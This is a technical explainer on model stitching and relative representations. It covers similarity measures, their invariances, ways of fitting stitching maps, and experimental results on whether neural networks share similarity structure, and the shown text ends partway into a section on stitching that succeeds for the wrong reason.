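# Relative representations and model stitching as tests of whether similarity structure alone suffices

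## The question and the concepts needed to follow it

Model stitching and relative representations are two experimental methods for studying the intermediate results that an artificial neural network computes between its input and its output. One can describe such a result by the numbers it consists of, or by how similar it is to the intermediate results for other inputs. The two methods test whether these similarities alone are enough for the processing that comes next.

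Model stitching joins the early part of one network to the late part of another through a fitted map. Relative representations replace each intermediate result with a list of its similarities to chosen reference inputs. If these similarities are enough for the late part to work, engineers can combine parts that were trained separately. The question also matters in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers largely compare brains with networks using tables of similarities and take a match as a sign that the two systems compute similarly. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) examine when this inference is safe in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* and find that it often is not.

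### Layers, activations, encoders and decoders

A neural network is a function made of a sequence of simpler functions called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, usually by computing weighted sums of its inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The last list is the network's answer, such as a score for each kind of object that a photograph might show. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the answers on a set of examples are good. It normally starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs of the same procedure end with different weights.

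An input's *activation* at a layer is the list of numbers the layer outputs for that input. A layer with 512 outputs turns each photograph into 512 numbers, which we can picture as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A thousand photographs give a cloud of a thousand points. An input's *absolute coordinates* are the numbers in its activation, with one axis for each of the layer's outputs.

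If we cut the network after some layer, the part before the cut is the *encoder*, which turns the input into an activation, and the part after it is the *decoder*, which turns the activation into an answer. These terms are most common for autoencoders, networks that have to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer. But Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, points out that we can split any architecture this way at any point.

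In one sense a decoder depends on absolute coordinates, since they are its only input. The open question is whether their exact values matter, or whether the whole cloud of points could rotate, shift or stretch without harming later processing, as long as the points kept their relations to one another.

Positions vary so much between training runs that we might suspect relations matter more. Maiorca shows this variation with five autoencoders that have the same design and were trained on the same handwritten digits. Each network represents the digits as a cloud of points in many dimensions. To draw the clouds on paper, Maiorca uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud spreads most. When each network is analyzed separately, the five drawings show the same clusters of digits in almost the same arrangement. When the first network's directions are used for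 all five, the other four drawings no longer line up. This evidence is only visual, and the separate analyses account for part of the match because each one picks axes to suit its own cloud. Still, new axes could not produce matching pictures from clouds whose points stood in quite different relations.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* to find out whether the differences between retrained networks are "genuine or just apparent". Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) revived it as a general tool for comparing networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) introduced relative representations in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. They credit Christopher Olah with first noticing, in a 2015 blog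 post, that retrained networks arrange their data in similar ways.

### Three ways to measure similarity

Anyone who speaks of "the relations" between activations has to say which relation. Take two activations v and w.

The *inner product* of two vectors v and w multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, v·w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. *Cosine similarity* divides the inner product by the product of the two lengths, v·w / (|v| |w|). The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. *Euclidean distance*, |v − w|, is the straight-line distance between the two points.

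The *similarity structure* of a set of activations is the table of all pairwise similarities under a stated measure. For N inputs, it has N rows and N columns. The table of inner products is more informative than the table of cosines or the table of distances, because both can be computed from it. (For distances, |v − w|² = v·v − 2v·w + w·w.) Theiss and colleagues work with the inner-product table because many published scores for comparing networks can be computed from it alone.

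For example, let x = (4, 3) be the activation for some input, and let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) be the activations for two *anchors*, reference inputs to which we compare everything else. The length of x is 5, so its cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8 with a and 3/5 = 0.6 with b. The pair (0.8, 0.6) is the *relative representation* of x, which replaces its absolute coordinates with its similarities to the anchors.

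Rotating all three points by 90 degrees about the origin moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and x to (−3, 4). The angles between the points do not change, so the cosines are still 0.8 and 0.6. But a fixed decoder's output can change even though the similarity structure does not. If the decoder's rule is "output yes if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and no otherwise", it outputs yes for x before the rotation, because 4 is larger than 3, and no afterwards, because −3 is smaller than 4.

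Shifting the original points by (0, 5) gives x = (4, 8), a = (1, 5) and b = (0, 6). All distances stay the same because the points moved together, but the cosines of x with a and b rise to about 0.96 and 0.89. Seen from the origin, the points now lie in a narrow cone, so every pair has a high cosine similarity.

The table below adds two more changes, doubling every coordinate and tripling only the second coordinate. Each pair of numbers lists the values for anchors a and b, in that order.

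| Change to all points | x becomes | Cosines | Distances | Inner products | First coordinate larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 0.80, 0.60 | 4.24, 4.47 | 4, 3 | yes |
| Rotation by 90° | (−3, 4) | 0.80, 0.60 | 4.24, 4.47 | 4, 3 | no |
| Doubling | (8, 6) | 0.80, 0.60 | 8.49, 8.94 | 16, 12 | yes |
| Shift by (0, 5) | (4, 8) | 0.96, 0.89 | 4.24, 4.47 | 44, 48 | no |
| Second coordinate tripled | (4, 9) | 0.41, 0.91 | 9.49, 7.21 | 4, 27 | no |

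In the last two rows, b is the more similar anchor by the inner product after the shift, although x's position relative to a and b has not changed. After the uneven stretch, b is the more similar anchor by all three measures.

### What each measure leaves out

A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying the transformation to all points leaves the measure's values unchanged. Rotations and reflections make up the *orthogonal maps*, which preserve lengths, distances and angles. All three measures are invariant to orthogonal maps, but they differ in which other transformations they are invariant to.

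Cosine similarity is also invariant to uniform rescaling, because it divides out the lengths, but not to translation. Moschella and colleagues accept this gap because networks commonly contain normalisation steps that centre the activations near the origin, though this holds better for some networks than for others. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* that cosine can be unstable when the mean of the cloud moves or when the cloud is stretched unevenly, and that uneven stretching is common in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They also note that the length that cosine discards can carry useful information, such as how confident the network is in a feature.

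Their replacement is the *whitened inner product*. It first subtracts the mean μ of the cloud and then squeezes or stretches the cloud until it spreads equally in all directions. Only then does it take the inner product. With Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction, the formula is

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

This measure is invariant to every invertible affine map, meaning any reversible combination of rotating, shifting and stretching. If each point x becomes Ax + c, the difference x − μ becomes A(x − μ) and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. The factors A and Aᵀ then cancel with their inverses in (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹, so the value does not change. The cancellation is exact only if Σ is the true covariance of the cloud. In practice, Svendsen and colleagues blend it with a perfectly round covariance, at a weight of 0.15, to keep the inverse numerically stable,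 which makes the invariance approximate.

| Measure | Rotation, reflection | Uniform rescaling | Translation | Any invertible affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Cosine similarity | same | same | changes | changes |
| Euclidean distance | same | changes | same | changes |
| Which points are nearest, by distance | same | same | same | changes |
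| Whitened inner product (exact form) | same | same | same | same |

The entries for the first three measures agree with the overview in Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks. The survey also gives the general definition behind the table. Two sets of activations are equivalent, relative to a chosen group of transformations, if some transformation in the group maps one set onto the other. A layer therefore has a separate similarity structure for each choice of what to disregard, and a choice that suits one case can be wrong in another. Most comparisons disregard the order of a layer's outputs, because their numbering is arbitrary. But disregarding rotations would make no sense for word representations whose axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".

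A similarity measure with more invariances is not necessarily better. Klabunde and colleagues report a dispute over whether a measure should be invariant to all invertible linear maps. One side favours this invariance because a linear layer right after the cut could undo any such map and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The other side replies that these maps do affect training, and that a measure with this invariance treats nearly all sets of activations as equivalent when there are more dimensions than inputs.

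In the two-dimensional example, if we compute the mean and covariance from x, a and b alone, the whitened inner product is −1 for every pair. It would be −1 for any other three points that do not lie on a line, because some affine map carries any triangle onto any other. The measure therefore can't be used to tell one triangle from another. It becomes informative again when there are many more inputs than dimensions.

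### Shared, sufficient, used

The statement that "similarity structure is enough" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The structure may be *shared*, meaning that two networks given the same inputs have nearly the same table of similarities. It may be *sufficient*, meaning that a decoder trained from scratch on the similarities alone can do the task. Or it may be what the network *uses*, meaning that the network's own later layers, without further training, depend on the activations only through their similarities.

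Whether the structure is shared depends on the measure, as expected from the tables above. Much of the current debate concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that increasingly capable models converge on one common representation. Early support came from similarity scores that rose with model capability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that part of this rise does not reflect shared content, because wider and deeper networks get higher scores anyway. The correction is to shuffle the pairing between the two networks' inputs many times, recompute the score each time, and count only what exceeds the shuffled scores. After this correction, little evidence remains that the overall geometry converges, but agreement about local neighbourhoods persists.

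*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that convergence is local. The earlier comparison set a local measure of *which* inputs are neighbours against global measures of *how far apart* inputs are, so it varied both the scale and the kind of relation being measured. To separate the two, the paper counts shared connections at both scales. For local relations, it counts how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. For global relations, it builds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each network, then counts the links that occur in both. Both counts stay well above chance after the correction, and they generally rise with model capacity.

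They then add distance. Each shared link gets a weight that shrinks as its two lengths diverge, at a rate set by a strictness parameter. A link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent keeps about nine tenths of its weight at the lenient setting and almost none at the middle setting. As the setting gets stricter, the scores fall and the trend with capacity flattens. This is partly arithmetic, since the weights can only lower a score and a low score leaves little room for a trend. Networks still seem to share which points are close to each other much more than they share exact distances. This is a concern for relative representations, because a decoder trained on cosines uses their values, so a correct ranking of the anchors may not be enough.

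Sufficiency is a separate question that can be tested on a single network. In the example, the cosines (0.8, 0.6) fix the direction of x but not its length, and (8, 6) has the same two cosines. The similarities are therefore enough to name the direction, but no decoder, however powerful, can tell from them alone whether the activation is longer than 7. The cosines of two networks can match perfectly and still lack the length information this task requires.

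Whether similarities suffice also depends on the kind of decoder allowed. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build their account on this point. They fix a family of predictors, such as all linear ones, and define *usable information* as the difference between the lowest prediction error the family can reach without the activation as input and the lowest it can reach with it. An activation may contain an answer in a form that a deeper decoder can extract but no linear decoder can. Two sets of activations may therefore be interchangeable for a richer family of decoders but not for a restricted one. A claim that similarities suffice is incomplete without a description of what the new decoder could compute.

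A similarity score is also usually symmetric, so if network A resembles B then B resembles A, whereas sufficiency can hold in only one direction. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of a layer's input and output. The input is enough to obtain the output, since the layer does the conversion, but the input may not be recoverable from the output if the layer discards information. Bansal and colleagues describe a case in which the similarity structure changes but sufficiency does not. Appending a thousand random, useless coordinates to every activation lowers scores that compare similarity tables, but a map into another network can delete those coordinates without hurting performance on the task.

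The claim about use is the hardest of the three to establish, because decoders that work differently can give the same outputs. In the example, one decoder uses the earlier rule and answers yes if the first coordinate is larger than the second. Another passes the two anchor inputs through the same encoder and answers yes if x has the larger cosine with anchor a. On the original points, the two decoders give the same answer for every possible x, so their outputs can't be used to tell them apart. They differ only when the encoder's output is rotated, which flips the first decoder's answer for x but not the second's.

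The first decoder also compares similarities, since the coordinates of x are its inner products with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). But those directions are fixed in the rule and do not rotate with the activations. The later layers of an ordinary network likewise compare an activation with directions stored in their weights, and in most architectures they have no access to the activations of other inputs. What counts as "using" a relation is also a philosophical question.

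Rotating the points can change a fixed decoder's answers, but not those of a decoder whose weights rotate with them. Our rule answers yes when 1·x₁ − 1·x₂ is positive. If we rotate its weights (1, −1) along with the points, they become (1, 1), and the sum for the rotated x is −3 + 4 = 1, the same as before. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives the general version for transformers. The adjacent weights can be adjusted to compensate for any rotation of the residual stream, the running sum of activations that passes from layer to layer, so that the network computes an identical function. The choice of axes is therefore arbitrary before training, but the trained weights depend on it. The paper also lists exceptions to the claim that the axes are arbitrary before training, including normalisation steps that scale each coordinate separately.

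The simple curves inside the layers are another exception. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes how a curve that acts on each coordinate separately singles out the layer's own axes, so activations may cluster along them. Rotating a point before such a step can change the result, even if the rotation is undone afterward. In the example, the common curve ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves (4, 3) as it is. But it turns the rotated point (−3, 4) into (0, 4), and rotating that back gives (4, 0) instead of (4, 3).

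So a network's output can change while its similarity structure stays fixed, and the reverse also happens. If every point in the example gets a third coordinate that the rule ignores, 5 for x, 0 for a and 5 for b, the cosines of x become about 0.57 with a and 0.78 with b. The more similar anchor is now b, but the answer for x is still yes. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in general, the similarity structure of networks with one hidden layer can change without changing the output. The inner-product table is a sum with one term for each neuron, so a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero adds its term to the table but nothing to the output. Theiss and colleagues also show that the symmetries they study, however complicated, act on the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons, and the room for variation grows with the number of spare neurons.

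They illustrate this with XOR, the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks that compute exactly the same function on this task can have nearly uncorrelated similarity tables, and networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derive both results for two-layer linear networks.

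These results show what is possible in small networks, but training may well favour some solutions over others. Theiss and colleagues find conditions under which choosing the smallest weights that implement a function removes the slack, so that features count in the similarity table according to their contribution to the output. Braun and colleagues find that networks which tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they arrange their activations. If large trained networks are under similar pressure, their similarity tables could be more informative about what they compute than the worst cases suggest. Even if a table reflects the function well, the later layers may depend on more than the table, and testing this requires changing the activations while keeping the later layers fixed.

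## Joining two networks with a fitted map

If a stitched model does its task well, the first network's activations contain the information the second network's later layers need, in a form the fitted map can convert. How much this reveals about similarity structure depends mostly on which maps the experimenter allows.

### The procedure

The *front network* supplies the early layers, and the *end network* supplies the late layers. The *stitching map* carries activations from the front network to the end network. An experiment has five steps.

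1. Freeze the weights of both networks.
2. Choose the layer after which to cut each network. For two networks of the same design, this is usually the same layer in both.
3. Choose a family of maps, such as all rotations or all affine maps.
4. Fit one map from this family on training examples, changing nothing else.
5. Test the stitched model on fresh examples and compare it with the end network alone.

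Write F for the front network's layers before the cut, E for the end network's layers before the cut, and G for the end network's layers after it. The end network alone computes G(E(x)). With a stitching map T, the stitched model computes

h(x) = G(T(F(x))).

For the comparison in step 5, Bansal and colleagues report a *stitching penalty*, the stitched model's error minus the end network's error. The penalty is negative when the front network's layers work better than the ones they replace. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) reports relative accuracy, the stitched model's accuracy divided by the end network's. Almudévar and Ortega use the same ratio but stitch in both directions and keep the lower value, since sufficiency may hold in one direction but not the other.

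Two models can also have the same accuracy but make mistakes on different inputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) therefore compares the two models' class probabilities on each input.

### The 1×1 convolution

In most image experiments, T is a 1×1 convolution. A convolutional layer outputs a list of numbers at each location in a grid, with one number for each *channel* (a visual feature that the layer detects anywhere in the image). A 1×1 convolution multiplies the list at every location by the same matrix and usually adds a constant.

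This makes the map small. For a layer with 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, the matrix has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. The whole activation has 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers, so an unrestricted linear map on it would need almost 17 million entries.

A 1×1 convolution can mix channels freely, but it can't move information from one location to another. Bansal and colleagues consider this an advantage. Shuffling the locations of every activation in the same way is an orthogonal map, so it preserves all distances and angles, but it destroys the spatial layout that later layers rely on. The stitching test detects this loss because a 1×1 convolution can't undo the shuffle. When they tried larger convolutions, up to 9×9, the error of the stitched networks barely changed. For transformers, they apply the same matrix to the activation of each token separately, where a token is one piece of the input, such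 as an image patch.

The inserted layer adds a little capacity. To control for this, *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) inserts an identical layer into the front network alone and into the end network alone. If the stitched model gains more than both of these, the extra layer can't fully explain the gain.

### Three ways to fit the map

One objective chooses T to minimise the average cross-entropy between h(x) and the correct label y. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Another objective replaces y with the end network's own output G(E(x)), so the stitched model learns to imitate the end network, including its mistakes. Both are forms of *task-loss matching*, in which the training signal passes back through the frozen layers G but changes only T.

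*Direct matching* does not involve G at all. It chooses T so that T(F(x)) is as close as possible to E(x), the end network's own activation for the same input. For linear maps, this has an exact solution. Put the front network's activations for n inputs into the rows of a matrix A, and the end network's activations for the same inputs into the rows of B. The matrix M that minimises the total squared difference between AM and B is

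M = A⁺B,

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, a generalisation of the matrix inverse to matrices that have none. Adding a column of ones to A lets the map include a constant shift.

If M has to be orthogonal, the task is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem and also has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition of AᵀB is USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S only stretches along the axes. The best orthogonal map is M = UVᵀ, which leaves out S.

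Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that task-loss matching can be too forgiving, because T can exploit irregularities in the later layers' decision rules, and that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises mismatches in directions that don't affect the later layers. They propose an intermediate objective that also matches the activations at the layers after the cut. Lenc and Vedaldi had earlier found this difference when they fitted maps to undo the effect of flipping an image upside down. From the third convolutional layer onwards, maps fitted to the task gave much lower classification error than maps fitted to the activations, although the latter reproduced the activations more closely.

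Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two task-loss objectives gave highly correlated results, whereas Athanasiadis and colleagues found that they can behave differently. Csiszárik and colleagues also found that task-loss matching sometimes got stuck in poor solutions when it started from random maps, but worked consistently well when it started from the direct-matching solution. A failed stitch may therefore only mean that a better map was missed, so it is weaker evidence than a successful one.

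### The first results

Lenc and Vedaldi's end network was AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. AlexNet's first choice was wrong for 43 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a collection of images showing 1,000 kinds of object. The front networks had similar designs but had been trained on ImageNet, on a collection of scene images called Places, or on both. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted a linear stitching layer for each front network using ImageNet's true labels. The table gives the percentage error of each stitched model.

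| Cut at convolutional layer | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on Places | Front trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

Without a map, the error was above 99 per cent, so the raw coordinates were incompatible. Fitting a map made the early layers interchangeable, even when the front network was trained on scenes, but the fifth layer was more specific to its training data.

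A control that Bansal and colleagues added in 2021 makes the perfect scores for the first layer less impressive. They stitched an untrained network with random weights to a trained end network, and the penalty was high at late layers but low at early ones. A good result at an early layer may therefore show only that the end network can work with almost any reasonable processing of the image. Lenc and Vedaldi report no such control.

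Bansal and colleagues' main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, using four versions of ResNet (a widely used type of convolutional network), a five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. The stitching penalty was at most 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, they stitched front networks trained without labels to an end network trained with labels, and the penalty was still at most 5 points. The untrained front network did badly at late layers, so the small penalties there reflect what training produced.

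They also showed why the map has to be simple. When they retrained all the later layers instead of fitting a small map, they could no longer tell from the result whether the front network had been trained.

Further experiments found effects that could not be detected with a symmetric similarity score. Front layers trained on 25,000 images improved an end network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. The early layers of front networks trained only to separate animals from objects worked as well as those of a network trained on all ten classes.

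Working independently in the same year, Csiszárik and colleagues compared task-loss matching with direct matching on pairs of networks that had the same architecture but different random initializations. With a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, task-loss matching came close to the end network's accuracy at most layers, and its lowest relative accuracy was 80 per cent, after the first convolution. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but its accuracy collapsed at several others. Stitching worked better with wider networks.

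They also tested Inception V1, an image classifier they trained to recognise 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces. Across nine layers, relative accuracy was 98.7 to 100.0 per cent with direct matching and 99.8 to 100.1 per cent with task-loss matching. With a front network trained on ImageNet instead of faces, task-loss matching still gave at least 97.0 per cent.

These percentages overstate the method's success, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute already yields 87.6 per cent relative accuracy. Measured from that baseline, the 97.0 per cent result recovers about three quarters of what the end network adds. The weakest direct match from ImageNet to faces, at 93.5 per cent, recovers slightly less than half.

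### What each family of maps can undo

If the stitching map reproduces the end network's activations exactly for every input, the family of maps it belongs to determines what the two clouds of activations must have in common. In the table, z is a front-network activation, Q is an orthogonal matrix, s is a positive number, A is any invertible matrix and c is a constant shift.

| Family | Map | What the two clouds must share |
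|---|---|---|
| Identity | z | All coordinates |
| Orthogonal | Qz | All inner products |
| Rigid | Qz + c | All distances |
| Orthogonal with uniform scaling | sQz | All inner products, up to one common factor |
| Invertible affine | Az + c | All whitened inner products |

When the clouds have the same number of dimensions, each condition also guarantees that an exact map exists. Choosing a family of maps therefore amounts to choosing a similarity measure. Success with an orthogonal map suggests that the clouds largely share distances and angles. Success with a free affine map shows much less, because the map can rebuild the end network's coordinates from a cloud with quite different angles.

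The three points from the earlier example illustrate this. Suppose the end network's activations are x = (4, 3), a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the front network's have the second coordinate tripled, giving (4, 9), (1, 0) and (0, 3). By cosine similarity, x is closer to a in the end network but closer to b in the front network. A linear map that divides the second coordinate by three still recovers the end network's activations exactly.

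No orthogonal map can take (4, 9) to (4, 3), because orthogonal maps preserve length. The Procrustes solution is a rotation by about 27 degrees, which takes (4, 9) to roughly (7.7, 6.2). An end network that only tests whether the first coordinate is larger than the second still correctly outputs yes, but one that tests whether the first coordinate is larger than 5 now gives the wrong answer.

An orthogonal map can succeed without an exact match if the errors don't affect the task, and some tasks tolerate large errors. Suppose the end network's later layers make a single yes-or-no decision by checking whether w·x is positive, for a weight vector w, and the front network's activations are an invertible linear distortion of the end network's. The distortion keeps the decision boundary flat, so some rotation always aligns it correctly, however much the angles have changed. With many classes,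 one rotation has to align many boundaries at once, which is possible only if the distortion largely preserves the relations between them. The success of an orthogonal map on a two-class task is therefore weak evidence that the networks share the same angles.

An affine map in d dimensions can usually fit d + 1 arbitrary pairs of points exactly. With so few examples, a close fit is no evidence that the two networks' representations correspond, and the map has to be tested on examples that were not used to fit it.

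### Orthogonal and affine maps compared

Direct matching translates between activation spaces without training any network. It needs only a set of *parallel anchors*, which are inputs known to correspond across the two networks. The idea predates its use in stitching. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to 2013 work by Mikolov and colleagues, who found that a single linear map can often align separately trained sets of word representations.

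Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) compared several families of maps on a large set of pretrained image and text encoders in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier to serve as the end network's later layers. They then translated activations from other encoders into that classifier's input space, using roughly as many anchors as dimensions.

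They fitted the affine map by gradient descent, the linear map (without a shift) by least squares, and the orthogonal map by Procrustes. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Own encoder" means no stitching took place.

| Data set | Own encoder | No map | Affine | Linear | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 95 | 16 | 92 | 88 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 coarse classes | 85 | 11 | 78 | 73 | 81 |
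| CIFAR-100, 100 fine classes | 76 | 7 | 68 | 62 | 71 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 88 | 15 | 86 | 83 | 85 |
| MNIST (digits) | 96 | 15 | 94 | 89 | 91 |
| TREC (types of question) | 87 | 20 | 82 | 74 | 79 |
| AG News (news topics) | 73 | 25 | 65 | 62 | 66 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 78 | 7 | 66 | 62 | 66 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 61 | 50 | 59 | 57 | 59 |

The orthogonal map does about as well as the affine map, and Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the relation between these encoders is mostly orthogonal. But their complete map can also stretch individual coordinates. Before fitting, they shift and rescale each coordinate of both clouds to have mean 0 and variance 1, and after the rotation they reverse this scaling for the end network. The map's success shows that angles are similar after this standardisation, though the angles between the raw activations could still differ.

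A second version of the experiment comes closer to testing raw angles. Maiorca and colleagues divide each activation by its length instead of standardising each coordinate, so the orthogonal map can only rotate. Orthogonal maps then reach 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 68 per cent on fine-grained CIFAR-100 and 60 per cent on DBpedia, compared with 93, 69 and 66 per cent for affine maps. Over all nine data sets, the affine map is ahead on seven, by at most 6 points, and level on two. The image encoders in particular keep most of their accuracy when the map can use only angles. Text classification loses more, and Maiorca and colleagues suggest that text encoders store more of their information in the lengths.

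In principle, the gap between the affine and orthogonal scores measures how much task performance depends on undoing uneven stretches and shifts between the two clouds. A gap of zero means that such distortion is either small or in directions that hardly affect the end network's answers. In practice, fitting errors also affect the gap. Every orthogonal map is also an affine map, so the best affine map can't be worse than the best orthogonal one. Yet under standardisation the orthogonal map scores higher on four of the nine data sets, so the affine map must have overfitted the anchors or its training must have stopped short of the best solution. For activations of 768 numbers, an affine map has 590,592 free parameters and an orthogonal map has 294,528, so the affine map needs more data to fit. The gap may therefore be small even when there is a real distortion, because the affine map corrected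 it imperfectly.

Lähner and Moeller, in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, reach a different conclusion using autoencoders, whose decoders reconstruct the whole image. They compare linear maps with rigid maps, which rotate and shift but never stretch. The table gives the reconstruction error, and "own error" is the error of the end network when it uses its own encoder. For the first three rows, they trained one design twice on MNIST digits and fitted the map on the full training set. The last two rows pair a convolutional autoencoder with a fully connected one on Fashion MNIST, using 100 anchors.

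| Front → end | Numbers per activation | Own error | Linear | Rigid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | 10 | 0.514 | 0.549 | 0.704 |
| Same design | 50 | 0.476 | 0.485 | 0.536 |
| Same design | 150 | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.487 |
| Convolutional → fully connected | 50 | 0.094 | 0.241 | 1.805 |
| Fully connected → convolutional | 50 | 0.066 | 0.217 | 0.558 |

The linear map is better in every row. The difference is small for large activations of the same design and very large between designs, where even the linear map more than doubles the error. Using small nonlinear networks as more flexible stitching maps did not solve the problem. They did well with the full training set but much worse with a few hundred anchors or fewer, because they overfitted the anchors.

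The rigid map may fail partly because it can't change the overall size of the cloud. If one autoencoder's activations are simply twice as long as the other's, every angle matches and relative representations based on cosines are unaffected, but the rigid map still fails. Lähner and Moeller's comparison can't distinguish this case from an uneven stretch that changes the angles, whereas the standardisation in Maiorca and colleagues' experiments removes differences in size before the rotation.

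The task also matters, because a classifier can ignore distortions that would visibly spoil a reconstructed image. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two sets of activations carry the same information about a detailed task, they also carry the same information about any coarser task derived from it. The reverse does not hold, and reconstructing the input is the most detailed task. Maiorca and colleagues' autoencoder tests are consistent with this, but only weakly. On CIFAR-100, the reconstruction error was 0.40 without a map, 0.05 with an affine map and 0.06 with an orthogonal one. They conclude that autoencoders differ by more than an orthogonal map.

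For classification networks, then, the evidence suggests that angles match closely enough for the task, especially between image encoders. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise found that at later layers, though not earlier ones, orthogonal maps were as accurate as unrestricted linear maps fitted by direct matching. Orthogonal fits have since become a common baseline. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026), for instance, uses a Procrustes fit on 1,024 anchors as the standard for its anchor-free method to match. Maps that can only reorder and rescale a layer's outputs are more restricted still and matter for the symmetries of particular architectures.

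### Why a fitted map restores absolute coordinates

Even the strictest of these successes leaves open whether the end network uses similarity structure. Its later layers are frozen, and their weights suit only one set of axes, so the map's output has to be in those axes whatever family the map comes from.

In the example where the front network's cloud is a copy of the end network's, rotated by 90 degrees, the anchors a and b are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the front network and at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the end network. The linear map that sends the first pair to the second takes any point (p, q) to (q, −p). It takes the front network's x = (−3, 4) to (4, 3), which are the end network's absolute coordinates for x.

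The front network's similarity table can't determine this map, because every rotated copy of the cloud has the same table. The map also depends on the orientation of the end network's axes. Direct matching gets that orientation from the end network's activations for the anchors, while task-loss matching gets it indirectly from how the frozen layers respond as the map changes. In both cases, the end network still receives absolute coordinates. A successful orthogonal stitch is therefore evidence that the two networks share similarity structure, but it can't show that the later layers depend only on that structure.

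One reason to keep these claims apart, according to Csiszárik and colleagues, is that centred kernel alignment (CKA) can't serve as the objective for fitting a stitching map. CKA compares two inner-product tables after centring both clouds of points, and it equals 1 when the tables match up to a scale factor. Any rotation of the best map's output would therefore have the same score, but most of those rotations would ruin the end network's performance.

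They also showed the reverse by stitching a trained ResNet to itself. They started with a map that changed nothing, then trained it to lower the CKA between its input and its output while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed. For comparison, the average CKA between the end network's activations and the converted activations of a separately trained ResNet was 0.92.

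The map in that experiment was deliberately pushed towards a different similarity structure, so the result shows that the later layers can tolerate such a change, not that stitching normally produces one. But a milder form of the change also appeared in ordinary fitting. When Csiszárik and colleagues began with direct matching on a ten-layer network and continued with task-loss matching, the stitched model performed better while its CKA with the end network's activations fell.

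## When a stitched network succeeds for the wrong reason

Task-loss matching trains the map only to make the stitched model's answers correct. The map may therefore produce any activation that leads the end network's later layers to the right answer, even one that that network's early layers would never produce. Several groups have used this freedom to build stitched models that score very well although their two halves have little in common.

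### Late layers in place of early ones

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers at different depths as well as matching ones. They trained 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of residual blocks, the groups of layers that make up a ResNet. When two blocks had grids of different sizes, the stitching map also resized the grid.

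They expected each block to fit only one or two blocks at a similar depth. Instead, a block from the front network could replace almost any block in the end network at the same relative depth or earlier. The output of a late block could enter the end network near its beginning, pass through the remaining layers, and still give an accuracy near 90 per cent. Stitching from early blocks into late ones worked much less well. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitching map was not doing the classification alone.

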